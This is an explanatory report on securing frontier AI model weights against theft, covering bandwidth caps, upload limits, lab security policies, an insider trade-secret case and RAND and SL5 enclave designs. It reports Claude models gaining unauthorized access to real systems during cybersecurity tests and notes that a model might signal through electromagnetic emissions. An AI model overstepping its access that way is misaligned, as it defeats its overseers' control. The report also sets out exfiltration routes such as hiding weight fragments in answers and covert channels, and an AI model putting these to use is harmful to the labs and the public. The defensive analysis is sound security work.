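| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A bandwidth cap slows a theft, but defenders still have to notice it and cut the connection before the thief has the whole file. OpenAI's targets for its monitoring system allow about an hour for an alert and the decision that follows. In that hour, a thief could copy 450 gigabytes (22% of the file) at 1 gigabit per second, or 4.5 gigabytes (0.2%) at 10 megabits per second. But the hour starts only when a detector picks something up. If that takes two weeks, a thief copying at 10 megabits per second already has three quarters of the file.

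Interrupting an attacker may not be enough, because the finished weights don't change. He can keep what he has copied and collect the rest in a later break-in.

An intruder who controls the software that enforces a cap can raise it, which is one argument for the hardware-enforced caps that the SL5 Task Force specifies. Legitimate bulk transfers are another problem, because a new checkpoint on its way to a backup or another cluster looks exactly like a theft. These transfers need an exemption or a separate route, and either would be an attractive target for an attacker. Anthropic has not explained how it handles such traffic.

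### When the answers outweigh the model

A model that serves customers sends out data all day. If a fleet generates one trillion tokens a day, and each token takes 18 bits, enough to distinguish about 260,000 possible tokens, the fleet would send 18 trillion bits, or 2.25 terabytes, daily, which is more than the whole weight file.

A fleet-wide cap therefore cannot work alone. It would have to allow an average of about 208 megabits per second, and a thief using all of that could copy the 2-terabyte file in 21 hours. A thief using 1% of it would need 89 days, and normal changes in customer demand could easily hide an extra 1%.

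Limits on individual machines make theft harder. Suppose the fleet has 10,000 servers, each of which may send half a gigabyte a day, a little over twice what its share of the answers requires. A thief would need about 11 years to remove the file with one server, 40 days with a hundred, and less than half a day with the entire fleet. The protection therefore depends on how many machines an intruder must take over and keep undetected, and it disappears if one compromised control plane gives him all of them.

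The idea of using the large size of model weights to prevent their theft predates Anthropic's caps. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked it out in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), though he expected that others already knew it. His strongest version limits the total data the servers may send during a model's lifetime. If that limit is smaller than the weight file, even an intruder who controls every server can't get the whole file out over the network.

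This depends on how many tokens a model generates for each of its weights. Under the scaling laws Greenblatt used, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens per weight. He reasoned that a lab whose best model processed far more tokens in use than in training would do better to spend more on training. So he expected a top model's lifetime output to exceed its size by a few orders of magnitude at most. He was less hopeful about cheaper models, which labs build to serve huge numbers of requests.

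Compression has to close the remaining gap. In his scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data center, and a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, runs both there and in an outer data center. The weaker model predicts each token of the strong model's answer. A method called arithmetic coding then uses very few bits for tokens that the weaker model predicted well and more bits for those it predicted poorly. The outer data center uses its copy of the weaker model to reconstruct the answer and sends it to the customer. Customers' questions, the strong model's private reasoning, and its discarded drafts never have to leave the inner data center.

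Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was possible in an optimistic case. Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the proposal, training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one and measuring how well it predicted the stronger model's answers. The result was below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the stronger model to be more predictable.

At 1 bit per token, the trillion-token fleet's daily output would fall from 2.25 terabytes to 125 gigabytes, and at 0.1 bits it would fall to 12.5 gigabytes. At the lower rate, a thief using the entire output channel would need 160 days to send out the 2-terabyte file, up from less than a day. The fleet would still send more than the size of its weights within six months. Greenblatt's calculation came out better because he assumed a much larger model, a future system with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote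 a short book for every person on Earth. At 0.1 bits per token, those books would total about 10 terabytes. The lifetime limit is thus most promising for very large models that generate relatively little text, and least promising for small, popular ones.

He estimated about a 25% chance that the scheme would cheaply ensure that attackers had to break into the building to get the weights, and about a 60% chance that compression and upload limits would be a useful defense without such strong guarantees. He noted that he was not a security expert and that the answer depends on figures only the labs have.

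Greenblatt listed several ways around the limit. An intruder could compress the weights, leave them in place and run the model unmonitored, or use the lab's own chips to train a smaller imitation and steal that instead. Greenblatt thought this last method would be hard to hide.

One reader suggested that a thief could steal the weights in parts by hiding a few bytes in each of many conversations. In the reader's example, hiding 128 bytes in each of 10 million sessions a month would leak a 0.64-terabyte model in about 550 months, but a billion sessions a month would cut that to 5.5. Greenblatt answered that a thief could use only a small part of the output, because customers read the answers and would notice if hidden data made them odd. He also suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behavior unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer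 fit together. These defenses seem plausible, but they rest on reasoning and one small compression experiment, and nobody in the exchange had tested them against a live attacker.

### Copies in other companies' data centers

Anthropic's limits on data leaving its own systems do not protect copies of the weights that run elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds, which puts the weights on machines in their data centers. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including logical separation, protection against insider threats and approval of access.

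In late 2025, shortly after Microsoft announced that it would offer Claude, a critic on an AI safety forum argued that this arrangement broke Anthropic's policy. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the cloud companies. All three cloud companies develop their own AI models and have custody of the hardware. The critic argued that such a team, with an executive's backing, could alter access records or redirect an installation to a machine of its choosing, and then read the weights from memory. The critic took Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, a way of hiding weights from the host, as a sign that ordinary data centers did not yet have the necessary protections.

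The critic's complaint was that a safety policy is of little use if the company that wrote it can interpret it to suit its current practice. The critic did not think hosting Claude there was especially reckless, and guessed at a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think attempting theft worth the risk within a year.

Much of the argument that followed was about the word "insider". The standard excludes insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". If "insider" includes technicians and managers at cloud providers, Anthropic has promised nothing about them. The critic and several people they had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that on the broad reading the exclusion would cover two or three thousand people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

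Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including those in the cloud. He would not discuss particular partners. According to the critic, he later added that the May 14, 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

A second employee first wrote that the threat was out of scope, but his explanation put much of it back in scope. He used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to access the weights, including some at partner companies, and he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. He considered people at partner companies to be in scope if they can reach the machines but lack that authorization. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted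 its partners' controls.

Another participant defended the providers. Amazon designed its Nitro system, the hardware and software that separate customers' virtual machines, so that no Amazon staff can read customer data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. Both points can be true, because a design that stops an administrator from logging in to a customer's machine may not stop a laboratory that can take the hardware apart. The review of Amazon's system is also no evidence about Google's or Microsoft's.

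On the second employee's reading, most data-center staff fall within the standard, and the question becomes whether Anthropic's confidence in its partners is justified. None of the replies contained evidence that would let an outsider check this. The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, but the definition in the February 2026 Risk Report still refers to access to systems and does not specify whose employees count.

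### A company-wide effort in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began strengthening the company's defenses, and this work took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its protection. Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models, was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were running AI agents internally at a scale the older access and monitoring systems were not built for. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features until they met fixed criteria. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

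Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The expiring approvals of 2025 had therefore not eliminated permanent access to the surrounding systems, much as OpenAI found with its own permissions. Automated accounts are attractive targets because they run at all hours and have no human user who might notice strange activity.

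Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as OpenAI had described doing in its research environment in 2024. With outbound bandwidth also capped, a thief would have to find an approved destination where they can read the data, then send the weights there slowly.

Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, in line with zero trust, so an intruder who controls one service still needs an identity that the next one accepts. Anthropic also retired shared internal services and old configurations, tightened workload isolation, and extended monitoring on individual machines.

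Most of this work came before July 30, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran in an outside company's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, but admits it relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Its security team now has to plan for theft of the weights, its own models breaking out, and stolen or misused models breaking in.

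On August 14, between the disclosure and that list, Anthropic published its second Risk Report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, summarizes the part on weights. The exclusions had not changed, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with new attack chains. The report lists ten controls, including the caps and two-party approval. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without identifying the six, so readers can't tell whether the caps are among them.

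Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because new computing capacity is coming online at several providers with uneven security, and better models are helping attackers faster than defenses are improving. Its own precautions against misuse and imitation also make weight theft more attractive, because they make it harder to get an unrestricted model in other ways.

### Contractors who used a model without its weights

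The August report also describes a case in which outsiders used a model without taking its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They then used Anthropic's models for purposes outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

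Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. It reports that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

Press accounts from that month probably describe the same incident, although Anthropic has not publicly connected the two. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a group including an Anthropic contractor guessed the model's location. They used information about the company's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web adds that the members shared a private online channel about unreleased AI models, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove they had access. Anthropic said at the time that it had no evidence of any effect beyond the vendor's environment.

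The inner boundary apparently held, but the contractors may never have tried to cross it, since an API key already gave them the answers they wanted. The episode is therefore a poor test of the weight store.

Several weeks passed before anyone told Anthropic about the incident on the vendor platform. At 10 megabits per second, two weeks is long enough to remove three quarters of the illustrative 2-terabyte file. Anthropic presumably watches the weight store much more closely than the vendor platform, but it has not published a detection time for the store, and the cap's value depends on that time.

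### Goals for 2027

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated October 19, 2026, sets two dated security goals. By January 1, 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI systems to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or suspicious behavior by human and AI insiders. This would address both the excluded insiders and the detection time, if the records are complete and an insider cannot edit them. By July 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to finish a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The full list is not public, so outsiders will have to rely on Anthropic's own account of whether it has met this goal.

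In October the company added the physical security of data centers and the security of the underlying computing platform to the list, because it is building its own data centers. For copies of the weights kept there, Anthropic would depend less on cloud providers' staff, but it would have to guard the buildings and vet the people who work in them itself. Other copies would remain in the clouds that sell Claude to customers.

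The roadmap also covers fully isolated networks, which Anthropic had said in 2025 might eventually be necessary. In May 2026, after initial discussions, it was skeptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but it had put little effort into the matching physical controls. It did not publish the result. It now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

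A related project checks that a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic says it aims to detect tampering with the answers, and it has begun signing all its internal token traffic for this purpose. The same check could also make stealing the weights piece by piece harder, because answers altered to carry hidden data would differ from what the model would have produced. This matters most for inference, because even an isolated system that serves customers has to let the answers out.

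## Google DeepMind's security levels and Google's internal infrastructure

Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips and serves them from its own cloud, so it avoids the problem, shared by OpenAI and Anthropic, of having another company's staff maintain machines that hold its weights. Google has published a policy on how strongly to protect models of a given capability and detailed accounts of its general infrastructure security, but very little on how it stores the weights themselves.

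### From capability to security level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, first issued the framework in May 2024, and version 3.1 dates from April 17, 2026. Each threshold has a recommended security level, numbered to match RAND's scale. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures, so each level describes which attackers to resist, and Google chooses the controls.

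In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security level | Google's reason for going no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Help people with low to medium resources cause additional severe harm | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Cyber uplift | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | 2+ | Automated defense and social adaptation can limit the damage |
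| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations | 2+ | Harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| AI research acceleration | Has already sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 | The speed-up comes from models built into workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| AI research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | None, but the whole field must adopt the level |

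Level 2+, Google's own addition to the scale, starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, sandboxes for untrusted input, simulated attacks by strong adversaries, and 24-hour incident response. Earlier versions of the framework recommended plain SL2 for the misuse thresholds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organization GovAI, lists the change among the main improvements. Level 2+ addresses roughly the attackers in RAND's OC3 class, for which RAND prescribes SL3. Google does not claim that 2+ is as strong as SL3, so 2+ probably offers only partial protection against them.

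Google mentions isolating model weights only in a footnote on level 4, along with better data center security and a smaller attack surface. The footnote on level 3 covers hardening, preventing data theft and ensuring that no one can gain access alone. Both footnotes list what the levels "may include", while RAND's measures for these levels are far more specific. Under this scheme, Google would not need a weight enclave until a model could replace whole teams of its AI researchers.

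The 2+ thresholds are already relevant. In October 2026 Google reported on its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the cyber threshold and the CBRN threshold for biology. Level 3 appears further off, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research has not significantly accelerated from end to end.

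### Whether the reasons hold

Google's argument on CBRN assumes that the thief and the user of the weights are the same person. An amateur who wants help with a weapon probably couldn't break into Google. But a state or a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, publish them or lose control of them, and the amateur would only have to download a copy. Google itself lists a leak of the weights among the dangers at this threshold.

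Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it expects defenders to adapt and considers the harm higher security would do to innovation unwarranted. This reasoning depends on defenders adapting quickly enough, and Anthropic warned in August 2026 that better models were helping attackers faster than defenses were improving. Google also defines only one critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Its recommendation for a model far beyond that threshold would still be security level 2+, unless Google revised it or the model had also crossed one of the AI research thresholds.

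A model crosses the level 3 threshold only after it has accelerated AI progress, so by then it has already been in heavy use under weaker protection. Google sets alert thresholds slightly earlier to give warning, and it says it applies some safeguards before a model crosses a critical threshold. It also says it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches that threshold. That could work for an extra approval step, but an isolated environment for weights takes much longer to build. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could make fully isolated networks work within one or two years.

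### Security that depends on competitors

Google believes its recommended levels will have "limited social utility" unless the entire frontier AI field applies them, because a thief who finds Google too well defended can steal an equally capable model from a less secure competitor. Google would then have slowed its own research without making the world much safer.

The argument works best for capabilities that several developers already have. If Google is ahead, thieves have no equivalent model to steal elsewhere, so Google's own security determines whether the capability spreads. The argument also lets every developer cite the others' inaction as a reason to wait.

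The comparison with competitors also affects which models Google may approve. A model normally needs the recommended security level before Google considers it acceptable to develop further or deploy. But Google can judge lesser protection adequate, for example if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Read literally, the first exception lets a competitor's poor security lower Google's own standard, though Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. The GovAI reviewer's main complaint is that outsiders can do little to hold Google to its judgments, because the company has not specified who makes which decision or who can block a deployment.

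### Identity in place of a trusted network

Google's infrastructure documents describe existing controls for all its services, not for weights in particular. In 2009 intruders broke into Google's corporate network in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Google responded by building BeyondCorp, a zero trust system for its employees. A proxy checks the person and the device behind a request, whether it comes from a Google office or a hotel.

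In its 2017 infrastructure overview, Google said that it assumes no trust between its services and does not rely on internal network segmentation or firewalls as its primary protection, though it filters traffic at various points. Its protection comes mainly from the identity under which a program runs, whereas much of the protection in a typical enclave comes from a machine's place in the network.

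Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, updated in June 2026, calls such an identity a production role. Any member of a role can read, change or delete the role's data and run code with its authority. So if a role can read a checkpoint, the checkpoint's security depends on who can join the role and what code can run under it.

### A service asks for a checkpoint

Suppose a model-testing service needs a checkpoint from a weight store. Google has not described its weight stores, so these steps apply its general controls to a hypothetical one.

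The first control applies before the service starts. A colleague must review any change an engineer makes to the service's code. Google's build system then builds the program from the reviewed code, and a check called Binary Authorization for Borg verifies where the program and its settings came from. Borg is Google's counterpart to Kubernetes. An intruder on the engineer's laptop can therefore propose a harmful change but can't simply start their own program under the service's identity.

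Borg then chooses a machine. Google sorts workloads into four classes of sensitivity and tries to run the classes in separate pools of machines, to limit what an intruder gains by escaping from one program into others on the same machine. Google says it has eliminated paths for lateral movement between the pools, which are its closest published equivalent to an enclave. The most critical services, which Google calls foundational, always run on dedicated machines.

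The service proves its identity cryptographically when it calls the weight store. The store accepts only callers on its list, which can include both services and engineers, according to MIT lecture notes on Google's design. An intruder who controls a server in the next rack may be able to send traffic to the store, but the store will reject it because that server cannot prove an accepted identity.

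The store might still be unable to identify the person behind the request. Google handles this for customer data with short-lived tickets. According to SecurityWeek, when Gmail needs a user's contacts, a ticket limits it to that user's contacts. Without a similar ticket for weights, anyone able to instruct the test service could have it read any checkpoint its role allows. Google has not said whether researchers' requests carry such tickets.

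### Where people can still get through

Google Cloud describes a set of controls called No Persons that restricts how engineers repair services by hand. Engineers normally work through proxies that run only predefined commands, and a second person must approve risky ones. As at OpenAI, an engineer who needs more access requests a temporary grant, in this case membership of the role, which requires a justification and another person's approval and typically lasts less than a day.

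Nobody can gain access to foundational services alone, even in an emergency, unless Google has locked itself out of its own systems. In that case, someone can log in without approval using keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google records the whole session, but the recording only helps afterward. Google presumably accepts this risk because otherwise nobody could fix the outage.

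Research is a harder case than maintenance. Google acknowledges that Binary Authorization for Borg can slow early development and experiments that involve no sensitive data, and that some workloads must always run without it. An experiment that loads valuable weights should not be allowed to run without it, but Google has not published how it classifies its AI research jobs. Researchers try out new code all day, so reviewing every change would slow them more than it slows people who run a mature product.

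Reviewed code can also go wrong when it processes hostile input, so Google requires a sandbox, such as gVisor, for workloads that handle untrusted data. Google's examples are other people's code and video encoding. The rule should also cover code that a model writes.

At Google, as at OpenAI, the largest remaining concern is the shared infrastructure, namely the code review system, the build system, Borg and the identity service. Google sensibly applies its strictest controls to these systems, but its published accounts don't include results from its penetration tests of them.

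### What is missing about weights

Several facts would let an outsider judge how well these controls protect Gemini:

- which sensitivity class the weight stores and training jobs belong to, and whether they have their own machines
- how many people and services can read a full checkpoint
- whether Google limits the volume of data leaving those machines, as Anthropic does
- which security level Google's current protection of its weights actually meets

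The Argon report does not appear to fill these gaps. Its chapter on safety and security mitigations has headings for training, safeguards on answers, monitoring, control of AI agents and trusted access for selected users, but none for the protection of weights. Zvi says Google keeps the details of its mitigations vague to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can reasonably infer that Gemini benefits from Google's general infrastructure, but they cannot confirm from the published documents that every copy of the weights is under Google's strictest controls. Google's silence also matters to Anthropic, because Google sells access to Claude through its cloud.

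### An insider who took documents

Google owns its cloud, but its own employees remain a security risk. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors alleged that he took more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one system for training models. None of the published accounts mentions model weights.

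According to The Hacker News's (2026) summary of the prosecutors' account, he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. He still worked at Google seven months after the last upload. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. By then he had founded a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be in the office.

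The controls on production roles offer little help against this, because Ding was reading documents his job allowed him to read. A rule allowing traffic only to approved destinations might not have helped either, since a Google laptop would be expected to connect to Google's cloud. A bandwidth cap of 10 megabits per second would not have stopped him. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages, which at an assumed 100 kilobytes per page would pass through the cap in under three minutes, while the illustrative 2-terabyte weight file would take 18.5 days.

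Stealing weights would have required a different approach, because terabytes of data can't be pasted into a notes application. An employee would need a role with read access to the checkpoints, or a colleague's approval for code that copies them, and then a way to move the data out. The case is therefore poor evidence about how well Google guards weights, but it does show that an employee could take the kind of know-how that an enclave does not cover, and that uploads could continue for almost a year.

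In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reasoning that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

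Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison on the remaining counts, and Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding was appealing his conviction at the time.

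## The enclaves specified by RAND and the SL5 Task Force

Google adopted the goals of RAND's security levels but not the measures that go with them. Those measures specify how far a lab should separate its weights from everything else, and include numbers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published for their own systems. Isolation begins at SL3. At SL2, weights must stay on servers instead of laptops, but researchers may still copy them to other servers in the company network.

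| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations, on machines that run nothing less secure | A physically separate setup, from one server to a whole data center, with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or special hardware modules that cannot output the weights |
| How people use them | Only through interfaces that make copying hard | Through simple, special-purpose hardware at every connection | In person inside the isolated network, or through a module that allows only inference and fine-tuning |
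| What may leave | Limits on some interfaces, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | A hardware limit on all connections together, for example 5% a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any means |
| Independent layers of defense | 2 | 4 | 8 |

### Using weights without reading them

At SL3, even authorized staff cannot open the weight files. RAND suggests three substitutes for direct access, and a lab can use different ones for different kinds of work.

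One way for researchers to use the model is through a set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns text. For fine-tuning, one function runs an input through the model and returns the final layer's output, and another takes corrections to that output and works backward to the input. Researchers can then test training methods without seeing the model's weights.

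Another option lets researchers run any code on a machine that limits its total output. RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model. But RAND advises labs to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is, because a thief can compress it or might need only part of it. One account would then need about eight years, and fifty accounts together would need two months. The number of accounts therefore matters as much as the quota, and RAND recommends a hard limit on that number.

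The last option is a sealed room where engineers can run any code on an isolated machine and see unlimited output, but no electronic storage enters or leaves. This option suits interpretability research best. It assumes that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper, and it is expensive to provide for many people.

RAND would allow 100 people to run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts it consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut that large was unnecessary or unworkable.

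### Where a connected enclave sits on the scale

A weight enclave inside a connected research network most resembles the protected setup at SL4, which is physically separate but keeps a few managed connections. SL4 requires much stricter controls on those connections than the labs have described. Each one has to pass through hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests. Changes to the interface code wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder with two employees' laptops can't propose and approve a change overnight. The lab also tests the isolation by running software inside the setup that keeps trying to reach the internet.

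The output limit is the hardest requirement to reconcile with selling access to a model. For the illustrative 2-terabyte file, a limit of 5% a year allows 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits per second. At 18 bits per token, that is roughly 120 million tokens a day, but the illustrative fleet that serves customers sends a trillion. Separate limits for each part of the fleet help only while an intruder controls few of the parts.

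The controls that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are mostly typical of SL3, such as approval by several people and restricted paths to storage. Anthropic's bandwidth caps are a step toward SL4, but the company has not said that hardware enforces them. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard commercial cloud services could not provide SL4 isolation, which requires at least a separate room for the lab's machines, though a custom arrangement might.

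Matching one row of the table is not enough to reach that level, because each level also includes measures for staff, suppliers, buildings and testing. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so an enclave with excellent network isolation could still fall short of SL3 if one insider can approve their own access. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects security teams to adapt them. A lab that claims SL4 is therefore judging which attackers it can stop, and auditors have no official checklist to apply.

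RAND's experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful for preventing theft, with little harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

For SL5, RAND would replace the ordinary connected enclave with a completely isolated network for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. In 2024, it did not believe that a lab could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Several people would have to approve anything taken out of that network, and each storage device would hold less than a hundredth of the weights.

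Production copies would run in a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules store cryptographic keys and use them on request without revealing them, and RAND wants the same for whole models. The module would process queries and perform limited fine-tuning but have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

### Enclaves inside an air-gapped network

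*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) develops this top level into a draft specification. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026, and a preprint followed in May. The draft is a set of additions to NIST's catalog of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The goal is for a lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. On its project web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force gives a target of three to six months and warns that, without a change of course, AI research will probably be automated before any lab reaches SL5.

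The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The draft can therefore propose a network with no external connections, which supports training, research and internal use but cannot serve customers.

The design has two boundaries. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which contains researchers' workstations, code, data and less dangerous models. The inner boundary surrounds one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the models the lab has decided need SL5 protection. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability all run inside an enclave.

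The outer network can extend to several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Encrypted links connect the sites, and each link has at least two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Both the network and the enclaves are called "air-gapped", meaning that they have no path to the internet. Neither fits the strictest definition of an air gap, a room with no cables leading out, because the network's sites are linked, and code enters the enclaves and answers leave them over managed connections.

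All the network's equipment, including workstations, must be in rooms built to rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive information. These rooms normally have no windows, and wireless devices are forbidden. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Machines that process the protected weights also need shielded racks, because a capable spy could read their electromagnetic emissions. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might be able to vary those emissions to communicate.

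### Signed code inside, experiments outside

A Weight Enclave runs only approved software. Engineers must test and sign every program before it enters, and the accelerators check the signature again before running it. Researchers may not code interactively, choosing each command after seeing the result of the last. These rules are stricter than those for RAND's sealed room at SL3, where engineers may run any software they like. The restrictions would slow interpretability research in particular, because each new idea for examining the model would need a tested and signed program.

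The authors are concerned that an attacker could leak data by running signed programs in a certain order, even if each program is harmless alone. They propose fixing the permitted order in advance or combining the steps into larger programs that the lab has checked as a whole.

These rules would make automated research almost impossible if the experiments had to run in the enclave, since AI models may write far more code than people can review. The draft therefore puts those experiments in the outer network. A protected model inside the enclave might describe an experiment, and a less capable model outside could write the code and run it in a confined environment with few privileges. The results would go back to the protected model. Unreviewed code never runs beside the weights, and if the confinement holds, an error in that code affects only the confined environment.

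Some experiments don't fit this arrangement. Testing a new way to fine-tune the protected model requires its weights, so either the enclave's approved programs must already support the method or someone has to test and sign new code. The most valuable automated research may be the kind that improves the best model, and the draft does not estimate how much of that research would have to wait for approval.

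### Getting results out through a narrow channel

A hardware device limits the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit is supposed to hold even if an intruder controls the software inside and nobody notices. Each lab is to set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers the lab expects.

The lab can reduce outgoing bandwidth in two ways. It can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so the data never crosses the boundary. Interpretability is an obvious case, because recording a model's internal values can produce thousands of numbers per token. The lab can also process outputs before they leave. A program in the enclave can remove a model's private reasoning from its answers, combine many test results into a summary, or send out only the plan for an experiment.

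Keeping reasoning tokens inside the enclave can greatly reduce outgoing traffic. If an internal fleet writes 10 billion tokens a day at 18 bits each, sending all of them out takes 22.5 gigabytes a day, and a thief using the whole channel could copy the 2-terabyte file in about three months. If 95% of the tokens are reasoning that stays inside, outgoing traffic falls to about 1.1 gigabytes a day and the theft takes nearly five years. If the lab also follows RAND's advice and counts the file at a tenth of its size, the theft takes about six months.

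This approach explicitly assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, a lab needs other controls. This assumption is more plausible for a lab using its model internally than for one serving the public, but it could fail in either case if researchers learn to put dangerous capabilities into small models. RAND raises the same possibility and says output limits might then stop working.

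### Attacks that the outer air gap removes

An enclave in an online network has to withstand intruders who are already in that network. If the surrounding network is also offline, an intruder first has to get into it without using the internet. The table compares the two arrangements as specified.

| What the intruder tries | Surroundings online | Surroundings air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a laptop by email and move toward the weights | Possible, if the inner rules have a gap | The machine that receives outside email has no path to the network |
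| Log in from elsewhere with stolen credentials | Depends on device and location checks | Requires entering a guarded room |
| Send new instructions to hidden malicious code | Possible through an allowed destination | The code must act alone or find a covert channel |
| Move stolen weights out of the research network | Possible through an allowed destination | Someone must carry them out, or find a covert channel |
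| Plant a flaw in software, chips or data before delivery | Possible | Possible |
| Recruit someone with approved access | Possible | Possible, but two people must be present |

The air gap also protects the research code, algorithms and model outputs in the outer network, which an enclave does little to protect. With the gap in place, a remote intruder can't easily steal techniques or collect answers to train an imitation.

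The remaining attacks suit a state better than a criminal group. Nevo's list of ways to steal weights includes side channels, which reveal secrets through emissions or other physical traces. RAND cites a press report that the Stuxnet worm entered Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers. Attackers can also target the links between sites, because an intruder in one office can try to reach the others.

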